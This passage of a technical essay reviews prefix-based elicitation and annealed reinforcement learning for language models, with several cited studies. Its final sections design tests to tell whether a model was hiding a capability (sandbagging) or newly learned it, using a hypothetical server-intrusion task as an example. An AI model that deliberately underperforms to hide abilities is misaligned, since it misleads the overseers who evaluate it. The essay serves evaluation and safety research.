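A rising curve doesn't prove that the idea was beyond the model. The curve can rise just because the prefixes come from a solution that was chosen because it worked. In the earlier example, the model has an unaided score of 3% and succeeds only when it starts by reading the server's configuration. Any prefix cut from a successful attempt includes that step, so the aided score is 30%, even though the model takes the step on its own in one attempt out of ten.

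Success can also fall as the prefix gets longer. *Re²* (2026) cut incorrect responses at several lengths and compared the model's accuracy from each cut with its accuracy from scratch. For most of these responses, accuracy had already dropped significantly after the first 20%. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) used a similar measurement to compare how well models recover from mistakes, with 32 continuations from each of nine cuts on 131 maths questions. An expert's opening is presumably correct, but it can still lead a model into an approach that the model handles badly. A low aided score is therefore poor evidence that the model would fail using its own approach.

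### Jumps on hard maths problems

Setlur and colleagues plotted accuracy against prefix length for five hard maths problems. They call a problem hard if the starting model has almost no chance of solving it in 512 attempts. On all five, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key state, and then jumped sharply. In their example, the key state is where the solution introduces a lemma named after Paul Erdős.

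The five curves illustrate the method but don't show how common such jumps are. For training, Setlur and colleagues chose prefix lengths at which the starting model was already reasonably accurate. Choosing prefixes this way nearly guarantees a high aided score, so a laboratory that does so should also report the rest of the curve.

A curve with a jump also gives an upper bound on how often the model finds the idea by itself. Suppose the model solves a problem once in 5,000 unaided attempts, and succeeds half the time, on average, when its opening contains the idea. Then it produces such openings at most once in 2,500 attempts, because otherwise it would solve the problem more often. This bound comes from rearranging the previous section's lower bound on unaided success. Both bounds describe how often the model uses the idea, which may be less often than it could.

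Setlur and colleagues' solutions mostly came from the starting model's own rare successes, so the jump marks an idea that this model could produce, though very rarely. Openings by a stronger author may contain ideas the weaker model never produces, or may require skills it lacks.

### Finishing a stronger model's solution

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether models can finish partial solutions by stronger models. They used ten open-weight reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. For each one, they chose maths problems that it had solved at most once in eight attempts. They then started the weaker model's reasoning with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the reasoning from a stronger model (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B) and let it continue.

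On the problems that all ten models had found this hard, no model's success rate averaged more than 9.2% across the four prefix lengths. Even with 80% of the reasoning supplied, the best model reached only 14.2%. Li and Goyal conclude that the models cannot use correct guidance to get past their own limits.

The scores were higher on each model's own list of hard problems, which included some that other models could solve. But many of the prefixes for these problems already contained the answer. Each cell in the table shows the aided score, followed by the share of prefixes in which the stronger model had already derived the solution.

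| Reasoning supplied | R1-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Llama-8B | LIMO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.6%; 7.7% | 20.8%; 5.4% | 12.6%; 2.6% |
| 40% | 23.1%; 17.2% | 29.6%; 15.7% | 18.8%; 4.8% |
| 60% | 33.2%; 31.3% | 40.0%; 27.6% | 24.4%; 11.6% |
| 80% | 43.0%; 46.2% | 49.7%; 34.8% | 30.0%; 21.8% |

As prefix length increases from 20% to 80%, the three scores rise by about 28, 29 and 17 points, and the share of prefixes containing the answer rises by about 39, 29 and 19 points. Leaked answers could account for all of each increase in score.

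Subtracting the second figure in a cell from the first gives a minimum for how often the model succeeded when the prefix did not contain the answer. For LIMO-32B, the minimum is 10 points with 20% of the reasoning and about 8 points with 80%. For R1-Qwen-1.5B at 80%, it is below zero, so the model sometimes failed even though the prefix contained the answer. Li and Goyal observed models rejecting a correct answer and then following a wrong line of reasoning.

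Even those 10 points may not be a gain. The curves start at a prefix length of 20%, and the eight attempts that Li and Goyal used to select the problems are a poor substitute for a fresh measurement at length zero. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time on average, it has about a 37% chance of solving it at most once in eight attempts, in which case the problem is selected. A fresh run without a prefix might also have scored close to 10%.

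Models might also struggle to continue a prefix simply because another model wrote it. To check this, Li and Goyal gave the models prefixes on problems the models could already solve every time, and all scored 98% or more. Li and Goyal take this as confirmation that the models lacked ability on the hard problems. The check shows that another model's text doesn't disrupt the models, but it can't show that they are able to use that text, because a model can ignore the prefix on an easy problem and still succeed.

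For coding problems, Li and Goyal also tested directly for leakage by closing the model's reasoning immediately after the prefix, which forced it to answer at once. Averaged over the four prefix lengths, R1-Qwen-1.5B scored 40.1% when it continued reasoning and 39.6% when it had to answer immediately, so its own reasoning after the prefix added almost nothing. R1-Llama-8B scored 54.4% and 44.3%, so its own reasoning added about 10 points.

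When the ten models tested could not solve a problem on their own, a long prefix raised their scores mostly because it contained the answer. These models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and stronger models may make better use of a prefix.

### Software repair with one or three steps supplied

The tasks that matter most for dangerous capabilities involve acting on a computer over many steps. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a short curve of success against prefix length for harmless tasks of this form. Its method, ASAP, tests base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair.

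The model works in steps, each consisting of some reasoning, a command and the computer's reply. Qin and colleagues gave the base model zero, one or three opening steps from another model's attempt at the same task and let it continue. They used 100 randomly chosen tasks and three runs of each. The table gives pass@1, the success rate per attempt, and pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. The last column is computed from the pass@1 scores.

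| Model | Steps supplied | pass@1 | pass@3 | Share of pass@1 that vanishes without the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 24.0% | 41% | – |
| | 1 | 27.7% | 43% | 13.3% |
| | 3 | 33.0% | 50% | 27.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 0 | 28.0% | 46% | – |
| | 1 | 32.0% | 53% | 12.5% |
| | 3 | 42.0% | 59% | 33.3% |

Removing a three-step prefix lowers Qwen's score by about a quarter and MiMo's by about a third. At least on average, the models achieve the rest of their success without a prefix. The scores at zero steps are still not fully unaided, because the software gave a model one written hint if it tried to submit without editing anything or kept repeating a command.

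The sampling error is considerable because each score rests on only 300 attempts. The gain from three steps is 9 points for Qwen and 14 points for MiMo. If the attempts were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 2 to 16 points for Qwen and 6 to 22 for MiMo, and the shares that vanish would lie between about 6% and 44% for Qwen and between 17% and 47% for MiMo. The gains from a single step, about 4 points each, are too small to distinguish from chance. Three attempts at one task are not really independent, which makes the scores a less certain guide to other tasks, but comparing prefix lengths on the same tasks removes some of the noise. Task-by-task results would show which effect is larger and whether the average hides jumps.

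MiMo scored higher than Qwen at every prefix length, and Qin and colleagues conclude that prefixes preserve the comparison between models. But the gap grows from 4 points without a prefix, which could easily be chance, to 9 points with a three-step prefix. The prefix may have helped MiMo more, which would exaggerate the difference between the models even though their order stayed the same.

Qin and colleagues took their original prefixes from three assistant models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7. When they replaced these with new prefixes by GLM-5.3-Flash, no pass@1 or pass@3 score moved by more than 3 points. This suggests that the scores depend little on which of these models writes the prefix. But all four are capable assistants starting on the same repair and may well have opened the same files, so the swap doesn't show whether the content of the prefix matters. None of the prefixes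 came from a human, and a human expert might start with a much more revealing step.

Qin and colleagues limited prefixes to three steps because some longer ones exposed parts of the correct repair. They checked that the shorter prefixes did not directly reveal the solution.

### Protocol or help with the task

Qin and colleagues describe the prefix as "protocol-level" guidance, meaning that it shows a base model how to take turns, issue commands and format its text. If they are right, the gain from the prefix has little to do with the difficulty of the repair, and the aided score is a fairer measure of what the model can do than the unaided score.

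Format clearly affects how well these models perform. On the same 100 tasks, Qwen solved 4.3% when the steps were written in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when they were written in the mixture of Markdown and XML that Qin and colleagues adopted. A model this sensitive to format could plausibly gain 9 points from seeing the right format in use.

Other details count against the explanation. Each prefix comes from an attempt at the same task the model is about to do, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that it may show how the software is organised or open files that turn out to be relevant. Finding the right file can be much of the work in a repair. One step is also enough to show the format, yet for MiMo the first step added 4 points and the next two added 10. This evidence is only suggestive, because extra examples of a format can keep helping, and the sampling error weakens it further.

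Qin and colleagues also tested checkpoints of their own base model. At the end of its second training stage, the model had more or less mastered the protocol, with 97% of its commands valid, but it solved only 10% of the repair tasks. An easy first test for Qwen and MiMo would be to compare their rates of valid commands at zero, one and three prefix steps. If the rate hardly changes, the protocol cannot explain much of the gain.

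How far the result carries over to dangerous-capability tests depends on where the gain comes from. Those tests usually involve assistant models that can already issue commands. For these models, any gain from the protocol should mostly disappear, while any gain from finding the right file would remain.

### Control prefixes

A more decisive test would replace the prefix with others that keep only some of its features. The table lists four such prefixes and the scores each explanation predicts for MiMo, which scored 28% without a prefix and 42% with a three-step prefix.

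| Control prefix | If the protocol explains the gain | If help with the task explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps from an unrelated task | About 42% | About 28% |
| Format only: three steps with trivial commands, such as printing the date | About 42% | About 28% |
| The original prefix without its key step, such as opening the faulty file | About 42% | Well below 42% |
| Same length but no use: three steps of reading irrelevant files in the right software | About 42% | About 28% |

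The true value may well lie in between, and 300 attempts could not reliably distinguish 35% from either extreme. Measuring a difference to within 3.5 points would take about 1,400 attempts per condition, which three runs of all 500 tasks in the benchmark would provide.

An unrelated prefix can itself lower a model's score. Li and Goyal took 200 maths questions that each of 15 models had solved in all eight attempts, and started each model off with part of its own reasoning about a different question. Qwen3-1.7B still solved 97% of them, but AM-Thinking-32B solved only 16.5%. If an evaluator used such a prefix as the baseline for AM-Thinking-32B, almost any sensible opening would seem to help a great deal. When Li and Goyal kept the opening paragraph of the model's original reasoning, which usually restates the question, AM-Thinking-32B's score rose to 55%. A control prefix should therefore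 at least restate the right task, and evaluators should report its score alongside the score with no prefix.

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) ran several controls of this kind on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers, such as 4, 5, 7 and 9, to reach a target, such as 24. A program can list every valid solution, so Zhou and Li knew which first moves could lead to one. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that they had trained by reinforcement learning on such puzzles. They kept its weights fixed and inserted different text after a failed attempt. The score is how often the model then reached a valid solution that began with the chosen first move.

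| Text supplied | Success |
|---|---|
| A general cue to try again | 1.5% |
| The first number only | 1.5% |
| A general plan | 2.3% |
| A misleading plan | 0.4% |
| One completed calculation | 21.1% |

The controls all stayed near the baseline, so the model needed a concrete first move, not just extra text or encouragement. In a separate test without the failed attempt, giving the model only the first number and operation ("Let me try: 4 *") raised success from 1.8% to 21.2%, and six rewordings of the hint all worked. Choosing the remaining steps at random would succeed about 7% of the time, so perhaps a third of the 21.2% required no skill.

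Zhou and Li also checked whether anyone could read the rest of the calculation directly from a prefix. This was possible on all 150 puzzles when the prefix was reasoning from the model's own successes, but on none of them when it was a short hint. By the time the model starts writing its answer, its reasoning has usually settled what the answer will be. When Zhou and Li cut successful attempts just before the first operation in the answer, the model finished 61.7% of them. When they cut just after that operation, it finished 99.9%. The plan was already in the text, so this jump does not mark a decisive idea, though it would look like one on a curve. Screening the prefixes for telltale words did not remove the plan.

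The hints also revealed ability that the model no longer showed unaided. Zhou and Li found 28 first moves that an earlier checkpoint had used but the later one never chose in 320 attempts per puzzle. When they supplied those moves, the later model succeeded 53% of the time. On a wider set of 276 moves that the model never chose, it succeeded only 8.7% of the time. Supplying the moves thus showed that the model could often succeed from some moves it never chose, but rarely from others.

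However, these gains are for particular routes to a solution. When any valid solution counts, the model solved 6% of the puzzles in the test set-up with no hint and 26.1% when given the first number and operation. Under its usual prompt, it solved 28.5% of the same puzzles without a hint. Most of the apparent gain therefore arose because the model did unusually badly in the test set-up without a hint. A second model was tested only under its usual prompt, and the same kind of hint lowered its overall success from 43.4% to 35.4%.

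## Reinforcement learning with prefixes that are shortened to nothing

A hint that raises a frozen model's score leaves open whether the model could learn to manage without it. To find out, an evaluator can train the model on the prefixed tasks and anneal the prefix, which means shortening it as the model improves until none is left. If the model still succeeds at that point, it is writing the whole solution itself. For a single task, the procedure runs as follows:

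1. Take a correct solution and cut it, for example after 80%.
2. Give the model the problem and the first 80%, and let it write several endings, say eight.
3. Check each completed solution and give it a reward of 1 or 0.
4. Work out the advantages and adjust the model's weights, counting only the tokens that the model wrote. This is called masking the prefix.
5. When the success rate passes a set level, say 50%, cut the solution earlier. Otherwise keep the prefix as it is or lengthen it.
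6. When the prefix is empty and the model still passes, stop training and measure the unaided score with fresh attempts.

If the prefix has *h* tokens, step 4 amounts to:

adjustment from attempt *i* = advantage of attempt *i* × gradient of [ln *P*(token *h* + 1) + … + ln *P*(last token)]

Each probability is conditional on the problem and all earlier tokens, including those in the prefix. If the sum began at token 1, every success would also push the model towards reciting the prefix. Setlur and colleagues found that training directly on very improbable solutions could make RL unstable, and in one comparison the reward collapsed. Even when the prefix is masked, the model can still learn from it, because the prefix is in its context while it writes the ending, and the same weights will later have to produce the opening.

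### A run that reaches zero and a run that stalls

Annealing lets the model learn from a series of fairly common successes instead of one very rare one. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, consider a task with *n* steps, each of which the model gets right with probability *p*. Unaided, the model succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. If the prefix supplies everything except the last step, the model succeeds with probability *p*, and training can make that step reliable. When the prefix is then shortened by another step, the model again has only one unreliable step to get right.

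In this invented example, a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, so its unaided score is about one in 1,000. The evaluator shortens the prefix by two steps at a time, and training raises the model's success on each new pair of steps from 25% to 95%. Run B differs from run A only in the first two steps, which depend on an idea that the model tries once in 10,000 attempts. Each cell shows the success rate at the start and end of training at that prefix length.

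| Prefix | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% → 95% | 25% → 95% |
| 60% | 24% → 90% | 24% → 90% |
| 40% | 23% → 86% | 23% → 86% |
| 20% | 21% → 81% | 21% → 81% |
| 0% | 20% → 77% | 0.008% → 0.008% |

In run A, the prefix length reaches zero. In run B, the model becomes very good at finishing the task but still can't start it. Without a prefix, only about one in 1,500 groups of eight attempts contains a success, so the prefix length stalls at 20%.

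Smaller cuts might rescue run B. The lower bound on unaided success also limits how much the score can fall when the evaluator removes part of the prefix:

success with the shorter prefix ≥ *P*(removed text) × success with the longer prefix

Removing three bits of text from the prefix lowers the success rate by at most a factor of eight. A rate of 81% would fall no lower than about 10%, which still gives training a signal. Removing a 60-bit prefix would take 20 such cuts. The factor-of-eight limit holds only when the prefix is part of the model's own answer, and a single surprising token can carry more than three bits.

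The example also assumes that practice on the later steps teaches the model nothing about the earlier ones. In experiments it often does.

### From game-playing agents to language models

The idea comes from training agents to play video games, where researchers called it a reverse curriculum. Salimans and Chen (2018) used a single demonstration to train an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The agent started near the end of the demonstration, and they moved the starting point earlier as it learned.

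According to Amani and colleagues, Havrilla and colleagues made an early attempt at the same approach with language models in 2024, on reasoning problems, and gained almost nothing. R3 (2024) cut solutions into pieces and trained on all the prefix lengths mixed together, so it didn't really shorten the prefix as training went on. QuestA (2025) put hints from human solutions into the prompt.

Amani and colleagues' own method, AdaBack, does anneal the prefix length, separately for each problem. It keeps a lower and an upper limit, initially 0% and 100% of the solution, and draws a length at random between them. If the average reward at that length is below a threshold, the length becomes the new lower limit. Otherwise, it becomes the new upper limit and the lower limit returns to zero. For example, a success at 70% sets the range to 0–70%, a failure at 30% then narrows it to 30–70%, and a success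 at 40% changes it to 0–40%. The upper limit never rises, so one lucky success lowers it permanently. AdaBack also removes the prefix entirely now and then so that the model gets some practice under test conditions.

Amani and colleagues' clearest result is on an artificial task. The model reads 16 binary digits and writes 16 pairs of digits. It can choose the first digit of each pair freely. The second must be 1 if the current input digit, the free digit and the last digit of the previous pair include an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Guessing gets all 16 pairs right once in 65,536 attempts on average.

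A one-billion-parameter Llama model first imitated 1,024 worked examples and learned the format but not the rule. Under standard RL, its reward then stayed at the 0.1 it received for correct formatting. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in under 700 training iterations, while with R3 its reward was still 0.8 after more than 16,000. Since neither imitation nor standard RL had led the model to use the rule, AdaBack's success looks much more like teaching than elicitation.

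The gains on ordinary maths problems are smaller. The table shows test accuracy for three-billion-parameter Llama base models. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and DeepScaleR is a much harder collection.

| Training | GSM8K | GSM8K in base 7 | GSM8K in pairs | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 63.7% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Imitation, then RL | 72.7% | 45.4% | 42.7% | 9.1% |
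| AdaBack | 73.3% | 43.9% | 49.2% | 10.6% |
| Imitation, then AdaBack | 70.7% | 49.9% | 42.2% | 12.5% |

AdaBack scores far higher than RL alone, but RL alone doesn't use the worked solutions. Imitation followed by RL does use them, and AdaBack's scores range from 1.5 points below that method's to 6.5 points above. Most of the improvement over RL alone therefore comes from having the solutions, whichever way the model learns from them.

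The paired problems show why a score of zero can mislead. Each task joins two GSM8K problems. A model that solves 63.7% of single problems should solve about 41% of pairs if it treats the two problems independently, yet RL alone ended at 0%. The model could evidently learn the individual problems, but RL got no signal from the longer task.

AdaBack didn't help when standard RL already solved nearly all the training problems, as with Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct on the MATH dataset. It also adapts less well on large datasets, because each problem comes up too rarely for the method to learn its right prefix length.

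### PrefixRL: fixed prefixes mixed with whole problems

Setlur and colleagues' PrefixRL leaves the prefixes unchanged and trains on prefixed and unprefixed problems together. They took a Llama model with eight billion parameters, which they had already trained to reason at length before answering, and selected 1,000 hard maths problems on which it had failed in all 512 attempts. For their main experiments, they kept sampling from this starting model until it had solved every problem once. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, which gave them 3,000 prefixed problems alongside the 1,000 originals. They did the same with solutions from a second starting model, Qwen3-4B.

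The baselines were:

- standard RL, with between 8 and 64 attempts per problem;
- imitation of the same 1,000 solutions, followed by RL;
- RL that also trained on the solutions directly, with weights to correct for their improbability;
- LUFFY, which mixes one supplied solution with seven of the model's own attempts.

Setlur and colleagues compared the methods using equal amounts of computation, including the computation used in all the failed attempts to find the solutions. Imitation followed by RL was the strongest baseline. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computation. When the training problems were given without prefixes, PrefixRL with Llama finished more than 45 percentage points ahead, at over three times the baseline's score. With Qwen, it finished 30 points ahead. The imitation baseline had used the same solutions, so this advantage comes from how PrefixRL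 used them.

The improvement carried over to other problems. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the Llama model's pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Setlur and colleagues don't specify whether 38.2% was the starting model's score or a baseline's. They report a 12-point gain over the strongest baseline, so imitation followed by RL would probably have produced about half of the 23-point rise. On HMMT 2025, another competition, pass@1 rose from 29.2% to 49.4%.

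PrefixRL also let the model solve more of the training problems. Pass@32 kept rising throughout training with PrefixRL, while it largely levelled off with the baselines. Standard RL concentrated its gains on a few problems, probably those where an early attempt happened to succeed.

### Improvement at prefix lengths the model never trained on

The main experiment included the unprefixed problems, so the model could practise on them directly. In a separate experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained only on prefixed problems, with prefix lengths within a fixed range. The model's score without prefixes still rose, an effect they call back-generalization.

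Success rose first near the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually with no prefix. So training with fixed prefixes can produce some of the effect of gradually shortening them (annealing). When the model trained only on very long prefixes, the improvement took longer to reach the unprefixed problems, but it was measurable after 800 training steps.

One explanation is that the model learns to finish from a good intermediate position, then succeeds whenever it reaches such a position without a prefix. Setlur and colleagues argue that this "stitching" can't be the full explanation, because training also changed how the model began unprefixed problems. The same weights produce openings and endings, so practice on endings can also change the openings.

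The evidence comes from tracking key terms in the model's reasoning on two hard problems. On one, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in nearly 90% of its completions. As training went on, the model used that theorem less and less and turned to Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of its completions at the start. The same shift occurred in its answers to the unprefixed problem, although it never trained on that version.

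So the trained model doesn't simply memorise the prefix and recite it. This matters to an evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding something, because if the model drops the expert's approach and succeeds with another, the expert's approach can't explain the success by itself. But two problems are a small sample, and a keyword is only a rough marker of strategy. The model also occasionally used Dirichlet's theorem before RL, so RL made a rare strategy common instead of producing a new one.

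Setlur and colleagues also tested two related problems, one about fixtures in a sports league and one about friendships among 300 people. Both come down to whether a network with certain numbers of connections can exist. They put the friendship problem and its solution in the prompt and trained the model to solve the league problem. Its pass@4 reached 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem, on which it had not trained. Standard RL on the league problem alone raised pass@4 there to only 18%. The advantage over standard RL disappeared when they paired unrelated problems. The model trained with the related pair was still very unlikely to write the supplied friendship solution word for word, so it had found its own way to express an answer.

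### The two theorems

Training on altered problems could in principle pull a model away from the original goal. Setlur and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the best possible model for PrefixRL is also a best possible model without prefixes. Let *J*(π) be the success rate of a model π added up over all the unprefixed problems. Let *S*(π) be the PrefixRL objective, which is *J*(π) plus the success rates on all *m* prefixed problems. The theorem is:

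if π maximises *S*, then π also maximises *J*

It assumes that every supplied solution is correct, and that the weights could take values at which the model writes each of those solutions with certainty. Call a model with those weights μ. The proof is short:

1. No success rate exceeds 1, so *S*(π) ≤ *m* + *J*(π) for every model.
2. The model μ always succeeds, with or without a prefix, so *S*(μ) = *m* + *J*\*, where *J*\* is the highest possible value of *J*.
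3. If π maximises *S*, then *m* + *J*(π) ≥ *S*(π) ≥ *S*(μ) = *m* + *J*\*. Therefore *J*(π) = *J*\*.

The theorem describes the best possible result, which training may never reach. A model that always succeeds with a prefix and never without one falls short of the maximum, but training can get stuck there because unprefixed attempts earn no reward. If the evaluator leaves out the unprefixed problems, as in the back-generalization experiment, the theorem no longer applies, and a model that cannot solve any problem without a prefix could maximise the objective.

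Human-written solutions may well satisfy the assumptions. A network with billions of weights can probably memorise a thousand of them word for word, and if it can, suitable weights exist. But a model that only reproduces memorised solutions maximises *S* just as well as one that understands the problems, so an evaluator can't use the theorem to determine which kind of model the training produced.

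The authorship of the solutions makes more difference to how fast the model learns. For an idealised version of the algorithm, Setlur and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ:

*J*\* − *J*(trained model) ≤ constant × [√(KL(μ‖π₀) / *T*) + √(ln(*T*|*F*| / δ) / *N*)]

For this bound, *J* is an average over problems. *T* is the number of training updates, *N* is the number of attempts per update, and |*F*| is the number of candidate functions the algorithm can use to predict success. KL(μ‖π₀) measures how improbable the supplied solutions are under the starting model π₀.

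If the starting model finds a solution within *R* attempts, Setlur and colleagues put the KL term at about ln *R*, which is 8.5 for 5,000 attempts. For a human solution of 1,000 tokens, at an illustrative 1.5 bits each, the term is about 1,040. The bound would then require about 120 times as many updates to guarantee the same result.

This comparison is too favorable to the model's own solutions. ln *R* reflects how rarely the starting model succeeds in any way, whereas the theorem assumes that μ always writes one particular solution. Even the model that wrote a long solution is very unlikely to produce the same wording again.

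Their other main result is a worst-case separation between PrefixRL and standard RL. There are tasks with solutions of length *H* on which, after *T* updates with *N* attempts each:

*J*(PrefixRL) − *J*(standard RL) ≥ 1 − *TN* · e^(−*H*)

The proof in the paper's appendix has a slightly weaker term, of order *TN* · 2^(−*H*). In the proof's example, the model must write a secret string of *H* binary digits and receives a reward only if every digit is correct. Standard RL has to guess the whole string at once. For 100 digits, a million attempts would almost certainly all fail. A learner that starts from prefixes of the string can discover the last digit in at most two tries, then the one before it, and so on, for at most 200 tries in an ideal case. The algorithm in the proof gets even more help, because it also receives the next digit half the time.

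This is a striking advantage for training, but the example should worry an evaluator. The starting model has no information about the secret string. By the end it writes the string unaided, because training has taught it every digit with prefixes written by someone who knew the whole string.

### Openings written by another model or by people

Setlur and colleagues also trained the Llama model on prefixes generated by Qwen3-4B, which is from a different model family and is their closest stand-in for a human expert. Qwen's prefixes worked about as well as Llama's own on the training problems and on AIME. Llama's prefixes helped Qwen less, probably because Llama was the weaker model.

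Back-generalization was less reliable with another model's text. When Llama trained only on long Qwen prefixes, its unaided score improved little even after 800 steps. A model may therefore score high when given an expert's long opening but never reach that score unaided. If these experiments used the same 1,000 problems, Llama had already solved each of them at least once, so the experiments don't test tasks completely beyond its ability.

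In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) chose maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each one, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution from which the model succeeded at least once. They put this opening in the prompt with an instruction to continue from it, then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without prefixes. They did not shorten the prefixes during training. The scores below are unaided scores on the 256 hard training problems.

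| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Standard RL | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| RL with human openings | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Imitation of the whole human solution | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of the human opening and the model's own successful ending | 5.1% | 24.5% |

The standard RL run reached 13.6% on pass@1 without the human openings. An evaluator who had run only the prefixed version might have credited the openings with the whole rise from 0.6% to 15.5%. The prefixed run scored only about two points higher on pass@1, a gap small enough that another pair of runs might reverse it. It scored nearly ten points higher on pass@16, so the openings mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at least occasionally.

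The problems were also easier than 128 failures suggest. The starting model succeeded on 0.6% of fresh attempts. A problem that the model solves 0.5% of the time has about a 53% chance of producing 128 failures in a row, so such problems would often have passed the selection test.

The openings mattered much more when the training set included 1,000 easy problems. Standard RL then reached 2.2% on the hard problems, while RL with human openings reached 14.0%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems that already bring rewards, at the expense of those that don't. An evaluator who mixes easy and hard tasks in training could therefore see no improvement on the hard ones even though the model could learn them.

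Imitation did much worse. When Qu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate human solutions, RL solved virtually no more of the hard problems than standard RL did. This result is relevant to Greenblatt's proposal to begin RL by training the model to imitate good human work. However, the human solutions were probably very unlike the long reasoning that the model normally writes, so work in a more suitable style might do better. Greenblatt's alternative of making small edits to the model's own attempts would avoid some of this mismatch.

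### When more help means less learning

Raising the aided score can lower the unaided one. Qu and colleagues repeated their training, changing only the prompt, which now told the model not to restate or paraphrase any of the human opening. The model solved more problems with the opening than it had after the first run, but fewer without it.

Qu and colleagues' explanation is that a model which goes back over the opening practises the steps it will later need to produce alone, and that it skips this practice under the changed instruction. Its unaided solutions also stopped resembling the human approach, though they illustrate this with only one problem. An evaluator who wants the prefix to shrink to nothing should therefore let the model repeat and revise the supplied text, even if this slightly lowers aided performance.

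The most extreme failure comes from giving the model a complete solution throughout training. Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, trained Mathstral-7B on about 8,800 maths problems with another model's draft solution in each prompt, then tested it without drafts on a separate set of 500 problems. The starting model scored 54.2%, and standard RL without drafts raised this to 70.8%. With correct drafts for the same problems, the score peaked at 57.2% and then fell to about 36%, because the model had learned to copy. A prefix that contains the answer also encourages copying, and 80% of a solution often contains it.

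Deng's best result, an average score of 72.0% over ten training runs, came from prompts that each contained a wrong draft for a different problem. The 1.2-point advantage over standard RL is modest, and the results on harder competition problems come from only two runs. Still, those drafts couldn't have revealed a solution, so the unusual prompts themselves may have improved the training. Before crediting an expert's opening with a rise in the unaided score, an evaluator should compare the run that used expert openings with one that uses irrelevant openings.

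Instructions can also reduce what a model learns from worked examples, an effect known as window shifting. If the training prompt asks for more of a behaviour than the examples show, the model tends to show less of that behaviour afterwards. For instance, training on fairly short answers with an instruction to be even briefer can make the model's later answers longer. The parallel with prefixes is loose, because window shifting occurs in imitation training and the added text is an instruction, not part of a solution.

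### What reaching zero shows

When an annealed run reaches zero and fresh attempts confirm it, the trained model can do those tasks unaided, whoever wrote the original prefixes.

The confirmation matters because a model can pass the threshold by luck. If its true success rate is 30%, it has about a 19% chance of succeeding in at least four of eight attempts, and a long run gives it many chances. The average prefix length can also mislead, because an average of 5% could mean that the model still needs a small hint on every task, or that it needs the entire solution on one task in 20 and no hint on the rest. The evaluator should report how many tasks reached a prefix length of zero and the unaided score on each.

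If a model can solve tasks after its prefixes have been shortened to nothing, that doesn't show that it could solve them before training. In PrefixRL's main experiments it could, as shown by the solutions it produced before training. When the prefixes come from an expert, there is usually no such evidence, and shortening them in small enough steps can teach a model a solution that it would never have found. Running standard RL on the same tasks with the same computation gives some idea of how much the prefixes contributed, as it did for Qu and colleagues. This comparison can't establish what the model could do at the start, because standard RL can also teach new abilities, and a model that is hiding an ability can make standard RL stall. Distinguishing abilities the model already had from those it learned in training requires tests on other tasks and on models whose hidden abilities are known.

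A run that stalls at a 20% prefix is just as hard to interpret. The last cut may have removed too much at once, or the expert's approach may not suit the model. A model that is hiding a capability also writes its own opening again at this point, so it can fail by starting badly.

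## Held-out unaided tests: telling hidden capability from newly taught capability

When a model solves a task unaided after training on that same task with prefixes, its success has three possible causes. Suppose the task is to break into a particular server through a badly configured backup program. The model may have been able to do this before training and stopped hiding it. It may have learned the technique from the expert-written prefixes. Or it may have memorised the commands that work on this one server, in which case it will fail on another server with the same weakness.

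Successful attempts at the trained task can look the same in all three cases. In an extreme example from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single demonstration of tic-tac-toe against a computer opponent, and most then scored close to 100%. The opponent always makes the same replies, so a model can succeed by repeating the demonstrated moves.

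Testing a model on held-out tasks exposes memorisation, because memorised answers don't solve new tasks. But the test doesn't distinguish a hidden capability from a newly taught one, since both can carry over to new tasks.

### Held-out tasks and a comparison model

To separate those two, an evaluator can put a second model, one that lacks the capability, through the same training:

1. Split the tasks into a training set and a held-out set, so that no held-out solution depends on a step that appears in a training solution.
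2. Choose a comparison model that resembles the tested model as closely as possible but lacks the capability.
3. Measure both models without prefixes on both sets.
4. Train both models on the training set, with the same prefixes, settings and number of updates.
5. Measure both again without prefixes.

The evaluator then compares the two gains on the held-out tasks:

difference in gains = (tested model after − before) − (comparison model after − before)

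In this invented example, both models score 2% on all tasks before training. The table shows unaided scores afterwards.

| What happened in the tested model | Tested model, trained tasks | Tested model, held-out tasks | Comparison model, held-out tasks | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It memorised answers | 60% | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| It learned a new skill | 60% | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
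| It released a hidden capability | 60% | 46% | 12% | 34 points |

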